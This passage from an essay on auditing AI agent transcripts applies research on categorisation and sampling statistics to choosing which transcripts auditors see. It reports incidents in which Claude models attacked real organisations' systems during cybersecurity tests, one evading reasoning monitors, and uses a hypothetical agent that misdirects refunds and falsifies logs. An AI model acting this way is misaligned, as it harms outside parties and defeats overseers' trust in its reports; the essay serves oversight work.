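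Love's explanation is that people base a decision on whichever few memories happen to come to mind. If one is of a game that the weaker team won, it misleads them. Training without upsets removes such memories, and he calls such training a "useful fiction".

Patil and colleagues used the generalized context model with a low γ to work out which training examples would be best for such a learner. The task was to sort lines into two categories by length. Near the boundary the right answer was partly random, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6% of the time. The table gives the model's predicted error rates after 20 training lines.

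| Training lines | Learner who recalls few cases | Learner who recalls many |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random lines with realistic, noisy labels | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Patil and colleagues then gave each of 600 people one of these sets and tested everyone on 60 lines. People behaved like the learner who recalls few cases. Those who had trained on distant clumps or evenly spread lines did best, followed by those who had trained on random lines, and then those who had trained on clumps close to the boundary. Poor eyesight was not the reason, since 97% of participants could say which of two lines near the boundary was longer.

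The evenly spread lines matter most for the conflict with Posner and Keele, because people who trained on these varied examples did about as well as people who trained on two clumps. Consistent labels and having some examples away from the boundary seem to have helped in this experiment. Making the examples of a category nearly identical brought no measurable further gain.

In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) found a similar result in a more realistic test. They trained people to classify breast scans as normal or tumorous. One group saw only scans that other people had found easy to classify, and the other saw a representative range. The group trained on easy scans was more accurate on a range of test scans, but had difficulty with scans very unlike those it had trained on.

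Mixing the two approaches has had less effect. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* compared two orders for learning to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Going from easy images to hard ones was modestly better than the reverse for learning and remembering the skill.

Idealised training therefore suits tasks where people choose between two known categories, feedback is noisy, and later cases resemble the training cases. Varied training is better when later cases differ greatly from the training cases, as the dangerous transcripts do in the isolated version of the refund case.

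Five typical refunds are also not an idealised training set in Love's sense, because they show only one of the two categories. People learning to read mammograms need to see clear tumours as well as clear normal scans. An auditor is also looking for rare cases, while an experiment that counts correct predictions gives higher scores to people who ignore them. For example, someone who always picks the stronger team will predict more winners than someone who tries to guess the upsets.

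### Causes removed from a list

People might correct for a narrow display by remembering that it leaves things out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, that tested a similar idea. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches.

College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. Both versions of the instructions warned that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

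One of the shortened trees lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree had put 39% of failures under those three branches and 7.8% under "other". The group with the shortened tree should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but it put only about twice 7.8% there. It assigned roughly four fifths of the 39% to the branches that were still visible.

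Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a second study, shortening the tree also lowered students' estimates of the overall chance that the car would fail to start.

As a rough comparison, suppose a display of the refund cluster lists payment disputes at 5.0%, harmless oddities at 3.0% and "anything else" at 0.2%, with ordinary refunds making up the rest. If the company deletes the lines for disputes and oddities, an auditor's estimate for "anything else" should rise to 8.2%. If the auditor moved only a fifth of the missing share there, as with the cars, the estimate would rise to 1.8%.

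Auditors could do worse than the participants in the fault-tree studies. Most drivers have heard of ignition trouble and could have thought of it unprompted, but an auditor may never have come across an agent that falsifies its log. On the other hand, those studies used written lists of causes. Five transcripts do not look like a complete list, so an auditor may find it easier to remember that there are others.

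*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three possible reasons for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to include everything important. The experiment found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear branches could add to the problem. A label such as "refund requests" is unclear in this way because a payment to the wrong account fits under it.

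According to the original paper, *Fault trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, people also judged a branch of the tree more important when it was shown as two separate branches, while adding detail to branches had little effect. So if a clustering algorithm splits routine refunds into card refunds and voucher refunds, auditors may give routine refunds more weight even though the transcripts are the same.

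### Naming some of what is missing

An obvious remedy is to mention a few of the missing possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking a category. In a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky, people thought a trial was more likely to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", although these mean the same thing. According to Tversky's support theory, the longer description reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, or makes them more prominent.

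Unpacking a category into examples can also make people judge it less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The named diseases seem to have displaced more typical and more common ones that people would otherwise have thought of. A display that illustrates "other failures" with an agent deleting the company's database might make auditors think failures less likely than if it gave no example.

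Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, tested whether people's probability judgments depend on how similar the named examples are to one another. In one question, some Italian participants judged how likely a businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Others read the same question with Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The two sets were matched on how typical and how likely the cities were, so they differed only in variety.

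Varied examples led to higher estimates. On a scale from 1 (impossible) to 11 (certain), the average with varied examples was 6.51 against 5.93 in a pilot study and 6.36 against 5.86 in a larger one. Each study covered 12 such questions. In a later experiment, 494 people each judged one question about either cars or illnesses, and the averages were 7.59 against 7.05.

The effect might arise because people who read about three eastern European cities took the question to be about eastern Europe. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found signs of such misreading for 3 of the 12 questions, but the effect was about as strong for the other 9. It also appeared in a question about a lottery, where there was little to misread. People imagined someone who held every ticket above 50 in a draw from 1 to 100. On a six-point scale, they rated the chance of winning "with ticket number 57, 74, 89 or any other"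 of those tickets at 3.98 on average, and with 70, 72, 74 or any other at 3.68, although the true chance is 50% in both cases.

People who had read varied examples gave higher estimates, but the cause is still unknown. They went on to name members from slightly more parts of the category (2.99 against 2.76), but this did not account for their higher estimates.

An auditor who reads "other problems, such as a wrong payment, a leaked address or an insulting reply" would probably expect more trouble than one who reads about three kinds of wrong payment. As the lottery shows, a higher estimate is not necessarily a better one. Varied examples move estimates in the right direction when people underestimate what is missing, as they did in the fault-tree studies, but nobody in these experiments had to find the missing cases.

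### Knowing how the examples were chosen

A display could also tell auditors how the examples were selected and leave them to correct for it. Research on causes of death suggests that this is hard. Newspaper readers see a selected sample of deaths. Slovic and colleagues describe two American newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases kill about 16 times as many people. Students and members of the League of Women Voters judged accidents and diseases to be about equally deadly.

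People's estimates of deaths closely followed the numbers reported in the newspapers. With true death rates held constant, the correlation was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that newspapers may also be responding to what their readers already find important. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people could not correct for influences like newspaper coverage even when instructed to avoid them.

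Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (2019), Brett Hayes, Danielle Navarro and colleagues showed people the same animals, all of which had an unfamiliar biological property. Some people learned that the animals were chosen because they belonged to a certain category, such as small birds. Others learned that the animals were chosen because they had the property. In all four experiments, the second group was less willing to extend the property to other kinds of animal.

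A simple calculation shows why this difference is sensible. Suppose half the animals on an island are small birds, and either only the small birds have the property or every animal does. If researchers pick five animals at random from those with the property, the chance that all five are small birds is 1 in 32 if every animal has it. Seeing only small birds in such a sample is therefore strong evidence that other animals lack the property. If the researchers tested only small birds, they would see five small birds in either case, so the absence of other animals is no evidence that they lack the property. The gap between the groups also changed with sample size and with how common the categories were, as this reasoning predicts.

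Showing only the transcripts nearest the centre resembles the case in which researchers tested only small birds. The selection rule excluded the 164 unusual transcripts, so their absence is not evidence about whether they are safe. But people who knew of this kind of selection generalised more broadly, having no evidence against it. An auditor who reads only that "these are typical examples" may become no more cautious, because the sentence doesn't describe what else the cluster contains.

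Not telling auditors how the examples were selected may be worse. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019), Hayes, Navarro and colleagues told some people that a helpful person had picked the examples and others that the examples were random. People who saw similar examples drew narrower conclusions if they believed someone had picked the examples on purpose. An auditor who wrongly assumes that five near-identical refunds were drawn at random could take their similarity as evidence that the whole cluster is uniform.

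The timing of the explanation also matters. Keith Ransom, Amy Perfors and colleagues (2022) varied whether people learned how a sample had come about before or after they saw it. The explanation changed how far people generalised only when it came first. This suggests that the explanation affects how people take in the examples, and that a footnote below the transcripts would come too late.

These results do not necessarily contradict the research on causes of death. Hayes and colleagues gave people one simple rule and a small sample, whereas a newspaper reader would have to correct for years of uneven coverage without knowing how uneven it was. An audit display is closer to what Hayes and colleagues tested if it states the rule and its consequences in numbers, although neither group of researchers tested auditors.

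### Choosing the number, the variety and the wording

None of these experiments establishes the best number of examples, but they suggest that adding more doesn't always help. After the first ordinary refund, others add little coverage, and under the exemplar model they reduce the weight of an odd example. If there is room for five examples, one or two ordinary refunds are probably enough. But an auditor who has to estimate how common a behaviour is needs a larger, random sample.

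The other places should go to examples that differ in ways that affect harm, such as which account received the money, whether the agent checked that account, and whether the log is accurate. Examples that differ only in tone or language take up places and widen the auditor's idea of what is acceptable without teaching anything about payments. Each example should also come with a clear verdict where the company has one, because people learn poorly from examples with unreliable labels.

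The worst example in a display should be chosen carefully. Slovic and colleagues quote research by the geographer Robert Kates on people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the largest recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Similarly, if the worst transcript is a rude reply, an auditor may stop imagining anything worse. A very alarming transcript can instead make the behaviour seem too common. An auditor who sees one falsified log among five examples might take the rate to be 1 in 5, when in the refund cluster it is 1 in 500, so the display needs a label explaining that the transcript was included because it is unusual.

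The explanation belongs above the examples. For five typical refunds, it could read: "A program picked these five transcripts because they are the most typical. Of the 2,000 transcripts in this cluster, 164 resemble none of these five. Those 164 could include payment disputes, garbled conversations or refunds sent to the wrong account." The company can count the 164 without knowing what they contain, by finding the transcripts whose similarity to every displayed example is below some threshold. The explanation's last sentence lists varied possibilities so that auditors do not have to think of them unaided.

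In the look-alike version, the same count would be 160. The auditor would then read in the note that the typical refunds resemble the other 1,840 transcripts, even though four of those are dangerous. The note should therefore also list the features the program compared.

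## Where model outputs differ from everyday categories

Most of the evidence on how people generalise from typical examples comes from studies that used birds, trees and invented shapes. Generalising this way works well for birds, because robins share so many attributes with other birds that a guess based on a robin is usually right. An auditor may reason the same way from ordinary refunds, with much less justification. Clusters of transcripts differ from everyday categories in four ways: an algorithm decides where a cluster ends, the auditor may know the cluster only from the displayed examples, some errors do far more harm than others, and a transcript can be dangerous without looking odd.

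### Boundaries that an algorithm chose

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, 1976) rejected the tendency among psychologists and anthropologists to treat the way people divide the world into categories as originally arbitrary. Rosch and her colleagues studied nine families of categories at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. In Rosch's later summary of the results, people listed very few attributes for furniture, many more for chairs, and not significantly more for kitchen chairs than for chairs. People could also recognise a chair from the averaged outlines of several chairs, but they could not recognise a piece of furniture from the averaged outlines of several pieces. Rosch called the level of "chair" the basic level, meaning the broadest level at which members still have a lot in common.

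The number of clusters determines how broad each one is, and that breadth may not match the level at which people usually categorise things. If a "refund requests" cluster is as broad as the category "furniture", an auditor who reads the transcript nearest its centre learns little about the rest. The right level also depends on the task. Rosch pointed out that a man choosing among chairs in a shop thinks in finer categories than "chair". An auditor checking payments likewise needs finer categories than one who only wants to know what customers ask about.

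K-means can also divide transcripts where there is no gap between them. Suppose the refund transcripts differed only in how frustrated the customer was, and were spread evenly from 0 to 100. With two clusters, k-means cuts at 50 and puts the centres at 25 and 75. Transcripts at 49 and 51 get different labels although they are nearly identical. With three clusters, the cuts move to about 33 and 67, and the centres to about 17, 50 and 83. The transcript at 50 is now the prototype of the middle cluster, although with two clusters it was as far from a centre as any transcript could be.

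Everyday categories have unclear edges too. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's sorting experiment, *Natural categories* (1978), people agreed that a chair is furniture but disagreed about items such as bookends. A chair remains a good example of furniture whether or not bookends count, but when a cluster is cut from a continuum, moving its edge also moves its centre.

This difference only slightly weakens the predictions about what auditors will conclude, since people judge some examples more typical than others even among odd numbers and made-up letter strings. It does more to weaken the reasons for thinking that auditors will be right. Feathers predict wings because the two occur together in the world, but a frustration score between 33 and 67 may predict nothing about where the money went.

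The damage varies between clusters. In the refund case, ordinary refunds and payment disputes form separate groups, so an ordinary refund still represents other ordinary refunds well wherever the algorithm sets the cluster boundaries. An auditor can test this by clustering again with a different number of clusters and checking whether the displayed examples are still near a cluster's centre.

### Knowing a category only from its display

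Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 20 students and 24 tree professionals to rate 48 species by how good an example of a tree each was. The students had seen trees all their lives but knew little about them. The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar the species were, with a correlation of 0.88 when other factors were held constant. Resemblance to other trees, measured by scientific classification, had no detectable influence.

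The students ranked the Amur maple first, although few of them had heard of it. The experts ranked it 46th. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the students assumed an unknown maple would be much like the maples they knew. An auditor could make the same mistake by judging a transcript typical because its cluster has a label such as "refund requests".

The display can also make examples familiar. *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction* compared the effects of averageness and familiarity in several experiments and concluded that people generalise largely from what feels familiar. The experiments could alter the advantage of familiar items by changing how easily people processed an item, without changing their experience of it. Robins are familiar to a birdwatcher partly because they are common, whereas five transcripts are familiar to an auditor because a selection rule put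 them on the screen.

The evidence on familiarity is mixed. In Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), familiarity did not predict typicality in common categories or in categories people form for a purpose. But Lynch and colleagues describe another study in which familiarity predicted ratings better than averageness did among people who knew little about the subject, while both predicted ratings equally well among people who knew more. Familiarity may therefore matter most when people have little other information, like an auditor who has just opened a cluster.

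People can form a prototype of a category without prior experience of it. The students who learned Rosch and Mervis's letter strings had never seen them before, yet they found some more typical than others. But they saw all six members of the category, whereas the auditor sees 5 transcripts out of 2,000. Someone who hears a claim about all birds can check it against the penguins they remember. The auditor has no such memories of the cluster, so showing only typical examples is riskier than it would be for birds. This lack of experience is the easiest of the four differences to reduce, because auditors can read more of the cluster.

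### Errors that cost different amounts

A category saves people effort by letting them ignore differences between its members, but this leads to some errors. If all errors were equally serious, an auditor who treated the whole refund cluster as ordinary refunds would do well. Only 4 transcripts in 2,000 are dangerous, so an auditor who judged every transcript "not dangerous" would be right 99.8% of the time.

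Suppose instead that 5% of the 1,836 ordinary refunds contain a slip, such as arriving a day late. Each slip causes 1 unit of harm, and each dangerous transcript causes 10,000.

| Transcripts | Number | Cost of each | Total cost | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds with a slip | 92 | 1 | 92 | 0.2% |
| Dangerous transcripts | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 99.8% |

An auditor who applied the 5% slip rate to the whole cluster would expect 100 units of harm, but the true total is about 400 times that. The harm figures are invented, but the imbalance does not depend on such an extreme value. If each dangerous transcript caused just 23 units of harm, the four together would do as much harm as all 92 slips.

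Cognitive economy, as Rosch described it, ignores only differences that do not matter for the purpose, so in principle it allows a rare but serious case to be kept distinct. But family resemblance, k-means and coverage count every member equally, however serious its consequences, so they can leave that case out.

Changing the weights changes the prototype. Suppose the company multiplies each similarity in Tversky's sum by the harm of the transcript being compared with the candidate. In the isolated version, a dangerous transcript scores 10,000, from its similarity to itself, and an ordinary refund without a slip scores 46. In the look-alike version, the dangerous transcript scores 25,046 and the ordinary refund scores 20,046. In both versions, the most representative example of the cluster's harm is a dangerous transcript.

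Because some transcripts are more harmful than others, an unweighted display is almost useless for judging total harm, although it may still describe most of the transcripts correctly. The company can't just switch to a display weighted by harm, because it would need to know how harmful each transcript is before choosing which ones to show.

### Odd and dangerous are separate scales

Whether a transcript is unusual is not a reliable guide to whether it is dangerous. The table sorts the transcripts in the refund cluster by both rarity and danger, counting the small slips as harmless.

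| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1,836 ordinary refunds | The 4 dangerous transcripts in the look-alike version |
| Odd | 100 payment disputes and 60 harmless oddities | The 4 dangerous transcripts in the isolated version |

Showing the transcripts nearest the centre covers only the top row, and searching for outliers covers mostly the bottom row. Farthest-first selection therefore has an 18% chance of showing a dangerous transcript in the isolated version but only a 0.2% chance in the look-alike version.

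Nature also contains dangerous look-alikes, such as the death cap, which can pass for an edible mushroom. Foragers therefore learn the specific signs that distinguish it instead of relying on general resemblance. Auditors may have more trouble finding such signs, because the danger often depends on how two parts of a transcript relate. For example, an account number is wrong only if it differs from the number of the account that should have received the money.

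*What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* (Rein, Goldwater and Markman) discusses what psychologists call role-governed categories. A lion and a spider are both predators because each hunts other animals, although they look nothing alike. Conversely, two payments can look almost the same even though only one is wrong.

Negation causes a similar problem. The simplest embedding of a sentence is a list of how often each word occurs in it, and the usual measure of similarity between two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The table compares two sentences with "the agent checked the account number".

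| Sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The agent never checked the account number | 0.94 |
| The agent confirmed the recipient's bank details | 0.59 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning scores much higher than the one with nearly the same meaning. Modern embedding models use more than word counts and recognise paraphrases far better. How well they separate a statement from its denial depends on the model, so a company should test its own. It could copy some ordinary refund transcripts, change only the account number or add a "never", and run the clustering again. If the altered copies land beside the originals, neither the clusters nor the distances from their centres will help an auditor find such errors.

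This difference limits the usefulness of typicality more than the other three. Even with better boundaries, more experience and cost weights, an auditor could not tell from a typicality score whether a transcript is dangerous.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search for rare and serious behaviour. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

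In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It disclosed them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that contained the fourth incident.

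Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched. An auditor who read a random 1% of the collection, the same share as the auditor in the refund case, would read 4.8 million transcripts and have a 6.8% chance of seeing at least one of the seven runs.

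Anthropic found the incidents by looking for a condition that made harm possible, not by looking for unusual transcripts. The transcripts were in some ways ordinary, since the models' assigned exercises included breaking into a target, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond those exercises. Most of the harm came from the targets being real. In the Mythos 5 incident, even a reader of the full transcript could miss this, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested AI monitors that read a model's reasoning, they caught the other main incidents but missed this one, because they concluded from the reasoning that nobody was being harmed.

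Anthropic also judged the incidents too leniently at first. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. Readers can therefore misjudge a dangerous transcript even when a display includes it.

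Behaviour that is rare in a collection may still be typical of a model in a particular situation. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation.

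A separate case supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor who dismissed one of the seven runs as a one-in-69-million event would have badly underestimated the risk in that setting.

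A reassuring transcript can mislead in the same way. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

### When the best example is an extreme one

Research on typicality also helps address the problems of cost and danger, because people do not always consider a category's average member its best example. Barsalou studied categories that people form for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best example of a diet food has no calories, even if no real food quite meets that standard. The best example of clothing for snow is a down jacket, because it is the warmest. Psychologists call such an example an ideal. Barsalou's experiments showed that both averageness and ideals can determine which members people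 find typical, and that the balance can change with context.

Ideals can shape natural categories as well. The tree experts in the study by Lynch and colleagues rated very tall trees highest, not trees of average height. They rated "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of maintenance, low. With other factors held constant, the correlation with the ratings was 0.54 for height and −0.59 for weediness. Resemblance to other trees had a weaker correlation, 0.35 in absolute value.

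Experts with different jobs had somewhat different ideals. Weediness mattered most to parks maintenance workers, who deal with the fallen branches, while landscapers and taxonomists also gave weight to height. Lynch and colleagues could not say what purpose height served, but suggested it may help distinguish trees from shrubs. *Ideals Aren't Always Typical* (Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel, 2006) cites a similar result from Burnett and colleagues (2005), who found that expert fishermen judged freshwater fish by how desirable they were rather than how average.

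An auditor's category might be "things this audit should worry about". In the refund cluster, this category has 96 members: the 92 slips and the 4 dangerous transcripts. In the isolated version, picking the most central member would yield a slip, because slips resemble one another and are far more common. An auditor who judged by ideals would choose a payment to the wrong account with a falsified log. Auditors responsible for privacy or customer complaints might choose something else, as the tree experts did.

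The wording of a request also affects which examples people choose. Kittur and colleagues taught 90 students to sort pictures of an octagon and a square by a relation between the two shapes, such as which was larger. The students then chose between a picture like those they had seen and one with a more extreme difference. Students asked which was the "better example" strongly preferred the extreme picture. Most of those asked which was "more typical" were consistent in their choices, but some favoured the familiar kind of picture and others the extreme kind. A company that asks its staff for "typical problems" may therefore get a mixture of common slips and serious failures, depending on how each person understands the word.

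Rein and colleagues showed a drawback of extreme examples in a study of 46 students. The researchers described an average and an ideal member of each of 24 categories, half of them role-governed, such as predator and job, and half ordinary objects, such as chair and truck. Using 11-point scales, the students rated how good an example each member was and estimated what percentage of the category would share an unknown "property X" if that member had it.

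| Kind of category | Member described | How good an example | How widely shared the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | Average | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary objects | Ideal | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Role-governed | Average | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Role-governed | Ideal | 6.9 | 5.2 |

In both kinds of category, the students generalised more widely from the average member than from the ideal one, even though they rated the ideal slightly higher as an example of the role-governed categories. The contrast was clearest for jobs. The students rated the ideal job a better example than the average job (6.8 against 5.1), but thought fewer other jobs would share its property (4.4 against 6.1).

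A second experiment, with 65 students, used invented groups of teachers. Some of the students learned that one group taught physical education, and they considered teachers who jogged every day better examples of that group than those who jogged once a month. But how far these students generalized a teacher's new activity to the rest of the group depended on how many other activities the teacher shared with the group, and how often the teacher jogged had no effect. This experiment is better evidence that averageness is what strengthens the inference, because the first compared existing categories that differ in many ways.

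An auditor can therefore learn from an extreme transcript what to worry about without being convinced that it happens elsewhere. That caution is sensible if the auditor wants to know what most refunds are like, but mistaken if the agent would do the same thing whenever the same circumstances arose, as the reruns of Mythos 5 suggest. The students could not tell these cases apart because "property X" had no known cause, whereas an auditor may be able to work out why the agent failed.

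An algorithm can find the transcript nearest a cluster's centre without knowing what the audit is for, but finding an ideal example requires someone to specify the harm that matters and judge the transcripts against it.

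## How much a clean set of examples can rule out

Suppose an auditor reads five of the 2,000 transcripts in the refund cluster and finds nothing wrong. What the auditor can conclude about the other 1,995 depends on how the five were chosen.

In the isolated version of the refund case, the five transcripts nearest the centre would be ordinary refunds even if all 64 isolated transcripts were dangerous instead of 4. Showing an auditor those five therefore provides no evidence about how many of the 64 are dangerous.

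Five transcripts drawn at random from the cluster provide some evidence. All five will be clean 99% of the time if the cluster contains 4 dangerous transcripts, and 85% of the time if it contains 64. With 200 random draws, those figures fall to 66% and about 0.1%, so a clean sample of that size would practically rule out 64 dangerous transcripts.

### The rule of three

If a share p of a very large collection is dangerous, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

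p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper 95% limit is the rate p at which a sample of n examples would come out clean 5% of the time. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be less likely than that, so statisticians say that a clean sample excludes those rates.

When p is small, it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

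| Clean random draws | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Five clean transcripts therefore exclude very little. Even 200 clean transcripts, drawn at random from all 20,000, are compatible with nearly 300 dangerous ones.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. It recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculations. A company that treated 1.5% as its actual rate of wrong payments might spend heavily on the wrong problem.

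Combining limits makes them even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an auditor draws five transcripts at random from each of the 40 clusters and all of them are clean. The 40 separate limits add up to about 9,000 dangerous transcripts. The clusters are very unlikely to all be at their limits at once, so an auditor should calculate a limit for the whole collection from all the draws together.

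### How many refunds to read

The rule of three assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample. In the refund cluster, each transcript read leaves fewer unread, so the auditor needs somewhat fewer reads than the rule suggests. The chance that n random reads miss all four dangerous transcripts is roughly (1 − n/2,000)^4. This falls to 5% at 1,054 reads, a little over half the cluster, compared with about 1,500 reads if the same 0.2% rate held in an unlimited stream.

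These figures hold only if the auditor can recognise a dangerous transcript on reading it and already suspects the refund cluster. An auditor drawing from all 20,000 transcripts would need to read about 10,540 of them for the same 95% chance.

A rate this low still matters when many people use the agent. Four in 20,000 is 0.02%, or 200 wrong payments with falsified logs a day if the agent handles a million conversations daily. To rule out that rate, an auditor would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no such case. Ruling out a rate of one case a day would take about 3 million.

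### Sampling by cluster and by harm

An auditor who can read only a fixed number of transcripts can improve the odds of finding a rare case by using stratified sampling, drawing at random within each cluster but reading more from some clusters than from others. The usual display of five transcripts per cluster is a poor version of this, even when the five are drawn at random, because a transcript in a large cluster is less likely to appear than one in a small cluster.

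The auditor can remove this imbalance by making the number of reads proportional to each cluster's size. They can also multiply the size by the harm a failure there could do. Suppose the company judges that a failure in a refund could do ten times as much harm as one elsewhere. The 2,000 refund transcripts then count as 20,000, against 18,000 for all the others, and get 105 of the 200 reads.

| How the auditor divides 200 reads | Reads in the refund cluster | Chance of drawing a dangerous transcript |
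|---|---|---|
| Five per cluster | 5 | 1.0% |
| In proportion to size | 20 | 3.9% |
| In proportion to size times possible harm | 105 | 19.4% |
| All in the refund cluster | 200 | 34.4% |

A sample weighted by harm over-represents refunds, so its raw rate is misleading. If one of the 200 transcripts is dangerous and it comes from the refund cluster, applying the raw rate of 0.5% to the whole collection gives an estimate of 100 dangerous transcripts. To correct this, the auditor multiplies each dangerous transcript by the size of its cluster divided by the number of transcripts read from that cluster. For refunds this is 2,000/105, or about 19, so the corrected estimate is about 19 dangerous transcripts.

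The true number of dangerous transcripts is 4. The estimate is unbiased, so it would average 4 over many repetitions of the audit. The auditor finds 0.21 dangerous transcripts on average, and 0.21 × 19 is about 4. But in any one audit, the estimate is 0 about 81% of the time and at least 19 otherwise.

Concentrating on refunds also leaves 95 reads for the other 39 clusters combined. If all 95 are clean, they rule out only rates above about 3%.

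Weighting can correct for uneven selection only if every transcript had some chance of being selected and the auditor knows what that chance was. It can't correct a sample of only the transcripts nearest the centre, because the others had no chance of selection. For the same reason, a company should randomly select at least a few transcripts from clusters it considers harmless.

Auditors can also divide a single cluster into parts. In the isolated version of the refund case, 64 transcripts resemble nothing else. A random 32 of them would include at least one dangerous transcript 94% of the time, and each transcript read would represent two of the 64. This takes far fewer than 1,054 reads. In the look-alike version, the same sample would contain no dangerous transcripts, so the auditor still needs to read a random sample of the ordinary refunds.

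### What financial auditors do

Accountants face the same choice when they check a company's books. The International Standards on Auditing distinguish between picking specific items and taking a sample. They allow an accountant to look for errors by picking payments that are large, suspicious or of a kind that has gone wrong before, but not to project the results onto the payments left unchecked. To draw a conclusion about all the payments, the accountant needs a sample in which every payment had a chance of being selected.

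The standard on sampling, ISA 530, also describes a method that weights items by value. Each unit of currency counts as an item, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. This resembles weighting clusters by harm, except that the harm a transcript could do isn't written on it, as the value of an invoice is.

Under ISA 530, an accountant who wants to treat an error found in a sample as an anomaly must do further work to become highly certain that it is not representative of the population. The similarity-coverage model predicts that an auditor who sees an isolated dangerous transcript will dismiss it as a one-off without any such work.

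An auditor of AI transcripts could adopt the same division by reading 100 transcripts chosen because they might show harm and 100 drawn at random, and reporting the two sets separately. If the random 100 were all clean, the auditor could rule out rates of harm above about 3%. Whatever the chosen 100 showed, the auditor could not use them to rule out harm in the other transcripts.

### Making rare outputs common, then correcting

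Auditors have other ways to measure a rare behaviour besides reading more transcripts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would respond harmfully if it received the same request many times. They first sent 313 harmful requests to each of five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74.0% of them drew at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

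Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and sample from the altered model. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

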